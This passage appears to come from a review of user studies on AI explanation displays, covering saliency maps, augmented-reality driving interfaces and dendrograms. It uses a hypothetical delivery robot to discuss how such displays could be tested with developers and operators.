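Tests of displays in cars also have to separate attention from understanding. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) describes a driving simulator that highlighted cars and pedestrians for people in a highly automated vehicle. In light traffic, drivers looked significantly longer at one pedestrian when the display highlighted her (p = 0.02), but not at a pedestrian in the same position in heavy traffic.

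The drivers also answered questions about the objects around them. The time they spent looking at an object had a correlation of only 0.12 with the accuracy of their answers, so it accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Eye tracking can show that a bounding box draws people's attention to a cyclist, but the developer still has to ask them where the cyclist is and which way she is going.

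The best display may also depend on what it explains. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, designed explanations for three levels of awareness: perceiving what is on the road, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Participants were more satisfied with visual explanations alone for perceiving and understanding, and with visuals and sound together for anticipating. Their satisfaction ratings don't show which version would have helped people take over from the car in time.

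### How people read a highlighted object

Viewers may reach different conclusions from the same saliency scores, depending on how a developer draws them. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested three kinds of drawing. A binary mask shows only the pixels whose saliency is above a threshold. A contour map draws lines through points of equal saliency, like the height lines on a hiking map. A heat map gives each level of saliency its own colour.

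Ninety people took part, 30 for each kind of drawing. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with one object outlined, alongside nine versions of the same saliency map that differed only in settings such as the threshold. The participant selected every version that matched the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the objects imperfectly, since everyone would agree about a perfect fit.

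People accepted about 0.8 more versions of heat maps and contours, and 0.4 more of masks, for each increase of 0.1 in intersection over union, the measure also used for bounding boxes, here applied to the overlap between the map and the object. Heat maps and contours let people disregard faint saliency around an object. A mask draws everything above the threshold in the same way, so people can't tell which parts matter least.

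People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the saliency spilled well beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of it. If the delivery robot's map covers the cyclist and a large piece of the wall behind her, many viewers will think the robot responded to the cyclist, even if it responded to the wall. A map that highlights only the wheel may be more faithful if the robot recognises cyclists mainly by their wheels, but viewers will be more likely to reject it.

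When a map spilled beyond the object, people preferred a higher threshold for displaying values, which shrinks the highlighted area. A developer could therefore make a poor map look convincing by adjusting the threshold until the highlight fits the cyclist. She should set the threshold before the test and use it for every clip, including those in which the robot makes a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues used only Grad-CAM maps, and participants judged only whether the highlight matched an object. The experiment shows how people read such maps, but not whether the maps help people predict what a network will do.

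### Why the results differ by task and audience

The mixed results from games resemble those from the much larger number of studies on image classifiers. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. In at least one comparison, 26 of these found that the maps helped, 14 found that they hurt and 33 found no effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find different results in different conditions. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests. The review also excludes studies that used videos, so it provides little evidence about agents in motion.

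Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults, especially when a network relied on part of the image it should have ignored. This fits the results of Greydanus and colleagues, who planted a fault of that kind. But the maps did not help people understand why a network confused two similar species of fox. A map can be bright on the fox whether the network gets the species right or wrong, so it shows viewers where the evidence is but not how the network uses it to choose a species.

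Some faults can leave a saliency map looking normal. In one reviewed study, saliency maps helped people judge a faulty network more realistically when it had learned a misleading association, but not when its training labels were wrong or some of its weights had been reset. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the network's predicted labels. A developer who tests her display with only one kind of fault can't assume that it will reveal others.

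Results also depended on the task. Saliency maps helped people predict the AI's behaviour or find its faults mostly when the AI was wrong, because the highlighted area could reveal a problem. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps helped only if the AI was right, because the highlight then directed them to useful evidence.

The delivery robot's developer wants to know why it fails, so a saliency map may help her most on the frames where the robot is wrong. An operator, however, has to judge from the scene whether the pavement is clear. If the robot has missed a pedestrian, its saliency map may draw her attention elsewhere when she most needs to notice the pedestrian herself.

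According to Müller, the SARFA maps that Puri and colleagues designed for a single chosen move helped experienced chess players choose moves, while two other kinds of saliency map made them do worse. Finding the right piece depends partly on knowing where to look, so a map that highlights the relevant pieces can help a lot, but players may overlook those pieces if the map leaves them dark.

People who know how neural networks work may get more from saliency maps than others. In the Ms Pac-Man experiment by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 19 participants had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among those shown important clips, the ones who also saw saliency maps chose the better agent in an average of 2.5 of the 3 comparisons, compared with 1.6 for those who saw no maps. But each average comes from only four or five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

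Knowing the subject of an image doesn't seem to be enough for someone to benefit from a saliency map. Saliency maps usually failed to make doctors more accurate at reading medical images, and they didn't help experts find mines in sonar images. These experts already knew where to look but had no particular reason to know what a heat map of a network's output means.

In interviews that Müller reviews, professional developers said saliency maps helped them form and test ideas about faults, but some stopped searching once a few examples had revealed an apparent problem. A test for developers could therefore involve planting two faults in the robot and counting how many developers find both.

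### Dendrograms

None of these experiments gave a dendrogram to the users of an agent, so they don't show whether a tree would help an operator or a passenger. The test of *DendroMap* by Bertucci and colleagues comes closer, but it used collections of photographs, and all 20 participants had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Participants worked with different pictures in the treemap and the t-SNE grid, and the researchers varied the order.

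Its results are another reason not to rely on preference. When asked whether they would like to use each display again, participants rated the treemap 6.65 out of 7 and the grid 5.80, a significant difference. But they were no faster with the treemap, and all 20 found the target pictures with both displays. When they estimated how common different kinds of picture were, the typical error was smaller with the treemap, but the paper reports no significance test for that comparison.

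A test for the delivery robot could use two robots, one of which often treats cyclists like traffic cones. Half of the developers would receive a dendrogram for each robot, and the other half a plain table of the distances between objects. Both groups would predict which robot is more likely to drive too close to a cyclist. The researcher could then check their predictions by running both robots past a cyclist in a simulator.

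The test should include dendrograms that suggest the wrong answer. A dendrogram might group cyclists with cones because both appeared in bright sunlight, even though the robot stops for cyclists and drives around cones. If developers trust that dendrogram as much as one that predicts the robot's behaviour, they need a warning beside it or a different display.
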